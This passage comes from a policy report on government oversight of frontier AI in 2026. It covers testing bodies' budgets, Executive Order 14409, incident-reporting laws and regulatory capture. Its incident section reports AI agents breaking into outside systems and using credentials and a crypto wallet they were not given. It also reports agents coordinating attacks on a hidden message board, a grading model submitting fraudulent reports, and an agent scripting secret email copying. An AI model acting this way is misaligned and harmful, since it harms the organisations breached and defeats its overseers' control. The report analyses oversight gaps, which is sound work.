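| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
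|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $10 million a year | About £66 million a year | Comes out of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Probably a few dozen, judging by the budget | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125, including lawyers and economists |
| Pay for specialists | Federal scale, usually up to just under $200,000 | About £65,000 to £145,000 | From roughly €50,000 |
| Can it demand information? | No | No | Yes |
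| Can it stop a release? | No | No | Not in advance, but the Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a model |

Leading AI companies advertise base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000 for experienced researchers, plus shares. Some researchers accept a large pay cut to work for a government, and UK AISI has hired several from the companies it tests. But a testing body that relies on people willing to take such a pay cut will struggle to grow quickly.

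### How little CAISI has to spend

CAISI, the part of NIST that tests frontier models, has about one-eighth the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI research at NIST in the 2026 financial year, but no more than $10 million of it for CAISI, Federal Budget IQ reports. If each tester costs $250,000 in salary, benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computers. OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to press reports, or about $10 million every six and a half hours.

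The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power, has a budget of nearly $1 billion a year and about 2,800 staff. It recovers most of the money in fees from the companies it regulates. It stations inspectors permanently at every nuclear power plant and can refuse a licence or order a reactor to shut down. CAISI may not need a budget that large, since only a handful of companies build frontier models. But NRC inspectors have the right to inspect a reactor without the owner's consent, and more money alone wouldn't give CAISI's testers the same right to inspect AI models.

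*NIST Budget Update*, a June 2026 presentation (Gates and Szakal, 2026), lists the administration's request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, so the proposed increase is good evidence that the White House doesn't simply want CAISI to decline. But even $28 million would be only about a third of what Britain spends, and in November CAISI's budget was still $10 million.

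CAISI's budget also understates what the American government can do. The NSA tests models too, and it has far more money and technical staff, although its budget is secret. The shortage of money and staff is mainly at CAISI, the civilian body that could tell the public what it finds.

### CAISI from 2023 to late 2026

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. It relied on voluntary agreements with developers from the start. In June 2025, the Trump administration changed its mission and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department complained in its announcement that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide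 AI Standards and Security*. CAISI later renegotiated its agreements with developers to match the Commerce Secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

CAISI still tests for serious dangers. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its focus. But CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An agency that promotes an industry abroad has a reason not to find that the industry's products are dangerous. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, because of this kind of conflict, and the NRC took over regulation in 1975.

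CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The White House forced out Collin Burns in April 2026, and about a week later Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over as director. Fall resigned in July, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported, and the administration gave no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would become acting head. CAISI has had no permanent director since.

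Other offices have taken the lead. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across the government. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant, but not CAISI. CAISI got its current name after Trump ordered agencies on 29 September to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (the text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

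CAISI is still formally part of the Commerce Department, but its staff reportedly now answer informally to a White House office. If so, the informality is itself a problem, because Congress may never learn of instructions given by phone, whereas it could question a formal transfer of authority. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants a law making CAISI a permanent part of NIST. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it wouldn't necessarily protect its director or its findings.

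### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order that now governs federal testing on 2 June 2026. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process for frontier models that works like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyberattacks. They also set a threshold.
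2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is building passes the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run essential services.
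5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The director of NIST is one of the officials whom the three agencies have to consult, but the order doesn't mention CAISI at all.

Participation is voluntary throughout, and the order expressly rules out using this process to create a licence or any other compulsory approval for new models. It also doesn't specify what should happen if the agencies find something alarming during the 30 days, so the developer could release the model anyway.

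An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, welcomed the change because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He also wrote that the framework should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber ability and not to "incremental version numbers". The order doesn't include that limit, and the threshold is secret. If the agencies follow Sacks's reading, they could miss an improvement like the one between two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The later version took over UK AISI's simulated company network twice as often as the first.

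Companies may feel pressure to join the framework even though it is voluntary. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise developers that staying out could make it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. This is a prediction by lawyers, and outsiders can't easily check it because the framework is unpublished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that in August the White House wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

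### Should the NSA set the test and mark it?

There are good reasons for this design. If the benchmark were public, a company could train its model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which techniques worry the government. The NSA knows attack methods that no university can study. Voluntary access also needed no new law, so the process could start within months. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* collects the views of researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In it, Rosen calls the benchmark and the closer coordination with industry "important steps toward a more systematic approach".

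The main objection is that nobody outside the government can check the result. Mingyan Liu argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the director's power, since the Treasury and CISA share the work on the benchmark, but they all answer to the same president. If the benchmark left out a kind of attack that new models were good at, a dangerous model could stay below the threshold without anyone outside the government noticing.

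Liu would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centres don't depend on developers for money, and their staff already work in secure buildings. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, and the whole period is only 30 days. The tests would also be more independent of the companies than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already has contracts with them. Even so, a second team with the right clearances could find errors the first missed.

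Another worry is favouritism. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could lead to "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using its technology. A company that fears this treatment may show officials as little as it can.

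The US government also has powers beyond the order, so officials can sometimes stop a model even though their testers can't. Later in June, the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, citing national security, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had dealt with the government's concerns.

The researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found several gaps in the order. The threshold covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help design a biological weapon might not qualify. Government testers may not keep up with the number of new models, and the order gives outside testers no apparent role. Hiring and security clearances are slow, so Joe O'Brien proposes a reserve of experts who already have clearances and could join the government in an emergency. He also wants the NSA to examine models that a company never plans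 to release. The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, and a model used only inside the company has no release date.

### What companies have to report

Federal officials have published advice on what a company should do when a model misbehaves before its release. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices, the ninth of which is to notify the government. The practices cover "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example. These wouldn't count if an attacker had tricked the agent into making them, because the agent would have been following somebody's instructions. The guidance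 is useful, but it is also voluntary.

Companies' binding duties come from the European Union and from American states, including California, New York and Illinois, whose measure is SB 315. The European, Californian and New York rules differ a good deal in what they tell officials about a model that only its maker uses:

| Rule | Does it reach internal deployment? | What must a company report? | To whom? | How soon? |
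|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Only if the company offers the model | Nothing | Nobody | No deadline |
| EU AI Act | Partly, if the model is also for sale in the EU | Models above the computing threshold, and serious incidents | EU AI Office | Two weeks for a new model; "without undue delay" for an incident |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Usually every three months for summaries; 15 days for an incident |
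| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Partly, through the company's safety plans | Safety incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough, or if independent scientists warn of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself and ask for access to the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of essential services to 15 days for some other harms.

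Companies have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, so officials may learn about a model while it is still in training. But these duties apply to companies that put models on the European market. The AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a model is put on the market, so a company that kept its best model for its own engineers might have no obligations to the Commission.

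California's SB 53 does better. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

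Suppose the model that can break into power stations belongs to a large Californian developer, and only the company's engineers use it. Under the executive order, the NSA would learn about it only if the company chose to report it. In Europe, the company might not have to report it. In California, the Office of Emergency Services would receive a summary of the company's own assessment within about three months, if that assessment covered the danger. But SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to send in its own testers or switch the model off.

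California's definition of a critical safety incident also leaves a gap. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, but most of the other cases require someone to have been hurt. If a model broke into another company's computers without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, the developer might not have to report it to the state.

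## Who noticed the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026?

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, often with nobody watching. In 2026, agents from at least three companies broke into other organisations' computer systems, or tried to, without being told to do so. Most of the agents were in testing or training at the time. The incidents test the first two steps of the reliance argument, which are whether a government gets access to the facts and whether it recognises the danger. Governments did badly, since a company, a victim or an outside researcher seems to have noticed first in nearly every known case.

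The delays in this table run from the start of each incident to the day a government learned of it, and to the day the public did.

| What happened | When | Who noticed first | When a government learned, and from whom | When the public learned | Delay in days (government / public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | Apparently Anthropic | By 30 July, from Anthropic's announcement if not before | 30 July | Unclear / at least 91 for the earliest |
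| Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test | May | Unclear | Unclear | September, from the press | Unclear / more than 90 |
| Agents tried to break into a US Education Department website | 17 June | Transluce, a nonprofit | 25 September, apparently from Transluce | Late September | 100 / about 100 |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June in the US, 19 June in Australia | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September, from OpenAI | 24 September | 83 / 97 |
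| An OpenAI model took hospital data from an unnamed government's website | June | OpenAI, months later | Unclear | Mid-October | Unclear / more than 100 |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 at most / 5, or 10 for OpenAI's role |
| An OpenAI agent hacked a New South Wales government system | About the end of September | OpenAI | Within 48 hours, from OpenAI | By 6 October | 2 at most / about a week |
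| Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in UK AISI's tests | 2026 | UK AISI | When UK AISI noticed | Afterwards, from UK AISI and OpenAI | None after discovery / unclear |

### Hugging Face and the alerts inside OpenAI

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, noticed the July attack on its own. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement. The company didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

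The authorities heard about this attack within days, but the attacker hadn't been identified. Hugging Face couldn't tell them that OpenAI had lost control of its models, because OpenAI hadn't realised it either.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In its technical report of August, OpenAI gives the dates:

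- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were behaving this way. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut it down and made repairs, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
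- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.
- On 19 July, another alert prompted an investigation, and the next day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand how significant the agents' messages were. The third step of the argument, getting a warning to the people who decide, had failed inside a single company, which is a problem for any government that relies on companies to report incidents. On 27 June OpenAI had the records, an alert and trained staff, but saw nothing serious enough to stop the test. A government inspector who saw the same alert might have stopped the test or accepted the same explanation.

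OpenAI later let outsiders investigate. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Six days is short for an incident of this size, but the investigators could check OpenAI's account against what the agents had done.

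### How Australia found out

The Australian case is the best documented, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of officials' emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. The agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

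Nobody in the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. By then, up to 54 days had passed since the breach, and OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but they didn't discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays Guardian Australia. Altman may not have known about the breach at the time.

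On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into AI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said that waiting and not going straight to ministers were both mistakes.

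The warning then took nine days to travel from a mailbox to the prime minister's office:

| September 2026 | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| 10th, 2.42am | Nobody yet: OpenAI's email arrives in a mailbox for tips from the public |
| 11th, 2.12pm | Services Australia's cybersecurity team, in its daily check of the mailbox |
| 15th, 5.26pm | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a digital intelligence agency |
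| 17th | Senior advisers to the minister for government services |
| 19th | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24th | The public |

Some of this delay was reasonable. The cybersecurity team had to check that the email was genuine, and a prime minister doesn't need to hear about every insecure website. The agency also took the portal offline on the same day it confirmed the flaw.

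But officials treated the breach mainly as a low-impact fault in an old website, rather than as evidence about an AI model. A briefing for the minister stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. Australia had set up an AI Safety Institute to understand such models, and its staff might have recognised what the incident meant. Nobody thought to tell them until the ninth day, when someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had contacted the institute. The reason given for contacting it soon was that "we will get asked when they were advised".

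The public did not learn of the breach for another five days. Meanwhile, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. There are good reasons to repair a system before announcing that it is vulnerable, but for nearly two weeks, Australians who took their government's silence to mean that nothing had happened would have been wrong.

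When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he said the agent had met clear blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he thought agents might also have interacted with three other government websites, and that Marles said those contacts appeared entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites, and the government was still learning the extent of the problem from the company.

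### American and Canadian government websites

The US government employs far more cyber specialists than Australia's, but it doesn't seem to have noticed the agents on its own websites any sooner. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might unintentionally intrude on government systems. The general danger was therefore known, even if nobody had connected it to particular visits.

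OpenAI acknowledged unusual activity by its agents on websites of the US Commerce Department and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One agent used login details it hadn't been given to download Census Bureau data, and another posted SEC information on an outside forum without being asked. In both cases the information was already public. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s risky AI agents crossed another line* reports that OpenAI did not consider these incidents security breaches, and that the agencies told the New York Times they had no evidence that non-public information was accessed.

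Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, found a more serious attempt. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website, then tried and failed to break in. The department learned of this on 25 September and confirmed that it had no impact. Transluce also found attempts against Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, apparently by an agent looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said there was no sign that anyone had compromised government systems. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reports hints of OpenAI's involvement in both cases but no confirmation.

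The agencies' statements are about damage, and both sites' defences apparently worked. But a website can repel an attacker without anyone learning what the attacker was. To a security team, 200,000 unwanted requests may look like ordinary automated traffic. The danger was a model that tries to break in when it can't find what it is looking for, and that is very hard to see from the outside.

In September, outside researchers also revealed that agents had taken over a German wiki, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had treated it as another example of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, but had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. The company pointed out that the industry has no standard for reporting misalignment. Without one, a company can keep an incident from officials by classifying it as a research matter.

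### What the companies' own records contain

Most of what governments now know about these incidents comes from OpenAI's search of its own records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In September, it found that a model had paid for something on 26 June with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. In another incident, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. OpenAI's page doesn't name the government.

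The search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. CAISI's annual budget of about $10 million would pay for less than three weeks of it, and CAISI has no right to the records. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, although many of the incidents were minor, such as an agent posting online when it shouldn't have.

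Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case involving Australian government websites. This may well be true, but the inquiry had to rely on the company's own account.

OpenAI seems to be getting faster at reporting incidents. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had let it warn the New South Wales government of a new hack within 48 hours. OpenAI took about ten days to disclose a 6 October incident in which a model used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports. On 18 November it disclosed a near miss from a few weeks earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

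OpenAI made these improvements voluntarily, after the Hugging Face attack had embarrassed it. In November it agreed to give deeper access to its models and internal systems to four outside organisations, none of them government bodies: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

### When the state ran the test

UK AISI is the clearest example of a government body noticing such behaviour first. In its cyber tests, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). OpenAI, which made some of the models, thanked the institute for identifying, investigating and sharing details of the activity.

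UK AISI could notice the break-ins because it was running the tests and had the records. But its tests also put outside people and organisations at risk by giving the agents the internet access they needed to act against them. The institute's success is little evidence that it would detect the same behaviour in a company's own training runs, because it doesn't have those records.

Private testers have had similar accidents. On 29 July Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, told the company that a mistake in Irregular's setup had let models reach the public internet, although the models had been told they had no access. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

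In the Gemini case of May, a model also reached real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Google confirmed it in September, after press reports. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, describes it as the first known case of its kind, but at least one of Anthropic's incidents was earlier. The order is easy to get wrong when companies disclose incidents months after they happen.

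### Incidents missing from the table

The table can include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which collects cases mainly from companies' own publications, warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe ones. Companies shared two of METR's cases anonymously, so the public doesn't know whose models caused them.

OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so earlier incidents may never become known. There may also have been many incidents since then. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, in a lawsuit filed in November, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI. No court has tested that figure, and the state may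 be counting minor events that OpenAI would not list.

OpenAI appears in most of the table's rows, but this doesn't show that its models are the most dangerous. It has searched its records on a huge scale and published much of what it found, while a company that never looks has nothing to disclose. For the same reason, the long delays of May and June may partly reflect how thorough the later search was.

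Most of the known incidents also did little harm. Governments could fairly say that their agencies watch for serious attacks and would notice if a model shut down a power station. They surely would, but only after the power went out. In the Medicare case, the agent read internal files and created a small test file on a government server, and nobody in the government knew for almost three months. An agent trying to do damage would have had just as long to act before the government knew.

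Finally, an intelligence agency may have noticed some of these incidents, perhaps while watching the same networks for foreign hackers, and kept quiet to avoid revealing its methods. Outsiders can't rule this out, but the Australian emails are some evidence against it. The day after ASD heard about the Medicare breach from Services Australia, it contacted OpenAI's local staff to ask what the model had been doing.

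## Does the AI industry's influence keep governments from acting?

A government that has found a danger may still fail to act because the companies that profit from it have lobbied against action. AI companies do lobby, and in 2026 governments weakened or delayed some rules in ways that parts of the industry had asked for. It is much harder to show that the lobbying caused these changes, or that they left the public worse off.

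### Why a small industry can beat a large public

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation it lives under and has it run mainly for its own benefit. One of his examples was the American limit on imported oil, which by his account cost the country $5 billion or more a year. Stigler thought voters would have rejected the limit in a direct and informed vote. But the cost was roughly $25 per person, too little for most people to organise a campaign over, while the limit was very valuable to oil companies. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of his theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups find it easier than large ones to organise.

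Stigler thought an industry would often rather have the state limit new competitors, pass rules that hurt rival products, or fix prices than give it money. For example, in the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway, even though a truck does the same damage to the road either way.

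The theory doesn't fit AI perfectly, because an AI catastrophe would harm each person far more than losing $25 would. But the catastrophe is uncertain and may be years away, whereas a company that avoids a rule benefits immediately.

Companies can also influence officials without spending money. An agency that gets its facts from a company may come to see a problem as the company does. An official who hopes to work in the industry has a reason not to annoy potential employers. And officials who spend years talking to the same executives may come to share their outlook without noticing, which scholars call cultural capture.

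### What would prove it

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture whenever an industry gains from a decision. They ask for evidence of three things:

1. Public loss: the person alleging capture has to say what the public interest is, in terms that others could dispute, and show that the policy goes against it.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
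3. Intent: the industry acted to bring about the shift, and its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to show capture, since a company can gain from a decision that officials made for other reasons. Carpenter and Moss accept that a test this strict will miss some real capture.

They also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is weak if industry influence makes a regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. Stigler worried mostly about rules that protect established companies from competition. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened, removed or left unenforced. This kind matters most to someone relying on the government to stop a dangerous AI system.

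### What seventeen experts said

Most lobbying happens in private, so researchers have asked people who observe it closely. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, and the rest were with people at universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The interviewees looked at a list of ways to influence policy and picked those that mattered most in AI.

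| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or supplying their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
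| Media capture | Influence on policy through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |

The interviewees ranked talk well above money as a way for AI companies to influence policy. A company can set the agenda simply by moving a discussion onto technical details, where it knows the most. The former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A company can also promote academics who already agree with it, so it doesn't need to change anyone's mind.

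Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, although many were concerned about how much influence the industry had.

Seventeen interviews can show which channels exist, but not how much each one changes policy. Wei and colleagues found the experts partly through their own contacts and deliberately excluded anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the interviews lack the industry's side. The list of channels may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also took place before Congress or the White House had made most of the decisions that people now argue about. The experts might give a different answer about donations, for example, after the 2026 elections.

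The interviews also show how hard it is to establish that the public has lost out. The experts named 14 goals that AI regulation should achieve. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but others mentioned innovation, competitiveness and privacy. A shorter government test might harm the public by one of these measures and help it by another.

### The order that Trump didn't sign

On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order on voluntary government testing of frontier models. About three hours before the ceremony, with some of the invited executives already in the air, the White House cancelled the signing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the draft as about as mild as a serious response could be. The order Trump eventually signed also made testing voluntary.

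David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, seems to have done the most to stop the AI safety order. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, officials had briefed him on the draft and he had signalled that he could accept it. Late the night before the planned signing, he began objecting that voluntary reviews could become compulsory in practice and that a future administration could abuse them. In the morning he called Trump without telling even his own staff.

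Accounts differ about who else was involved. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also warned Trump that the new system could hold back AI, according to enikos.gr's *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Musk replied "This is false" and said that he and Trump had spoken only after the president made his decision, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. One of the Post's sources partly supports him, saying that the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg came later in the day than Trump's conversation with Sacks. But Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, also reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House with the help of sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

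Trump signed a revised order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The main change cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days in the May draft to up to 30. Some companies had pushed for 14. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found only one other notable difference, a small change in which officials the agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the order a "minor win" for the industry. He thought Sacks had secured the delay but lost the larger fight, because "practically the same document was signed anyway".

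The case meets the second part of Carpenter and Moss's test, since the policy clearly moved towards what some companies wanted, though not by much. It also meets most of the third. Sacks and several companies acted on purpose, although Sacks was an investor and former official who didn't run a company the order would cover. It is less certain that they caused the shift. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he might have balked without any calls. But the White House had already sent invitations to the signing, so something probably changed his mind at the last minute.

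The case for capture is weakest on whether the public lost out. Thirty days leaves little time for long tests such as UK AISI's hardest cyber range. But Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accept that a 90-day wait is a real burden for a company in a fast-moving race. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, perhaps more than CAISI could have reviewed. Even with 30 days, the government has a process it didn't have before, so if this was capture, it was weak.

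### Europe's delay

The EU AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Companies were supposed to comply from August 2026, or from August 2027 if the AI was part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had publicly called for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Companies also had plenty of private access to the Commission. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which 77% of the registered meetings that senior Commission members held on AI in 2023 were with the industry. Two of their experts independently brought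 up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and lobbied for an exemption that would have helped it.

The intent and the shift are both clear, but the Commission had another reason to wait. The technical standards setting out how companies should comply were running late, and a regulator under no pressure from lobbyists might also have hesitated to enforce duties without them. Job applicants rejected by a faulty program must now wait 16 months longer for the new protections, though how much the public lost depends on how well the duties would have worked without the standards.

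The delay also says little about frontier models. The Commission's powers over the makers of general-purpose models still began in August 2026 as planned.

### Elections and state laws

In the United States, the industry has also put money into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026, Meta was reportedly planning to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. These figures date from months before the November vote.

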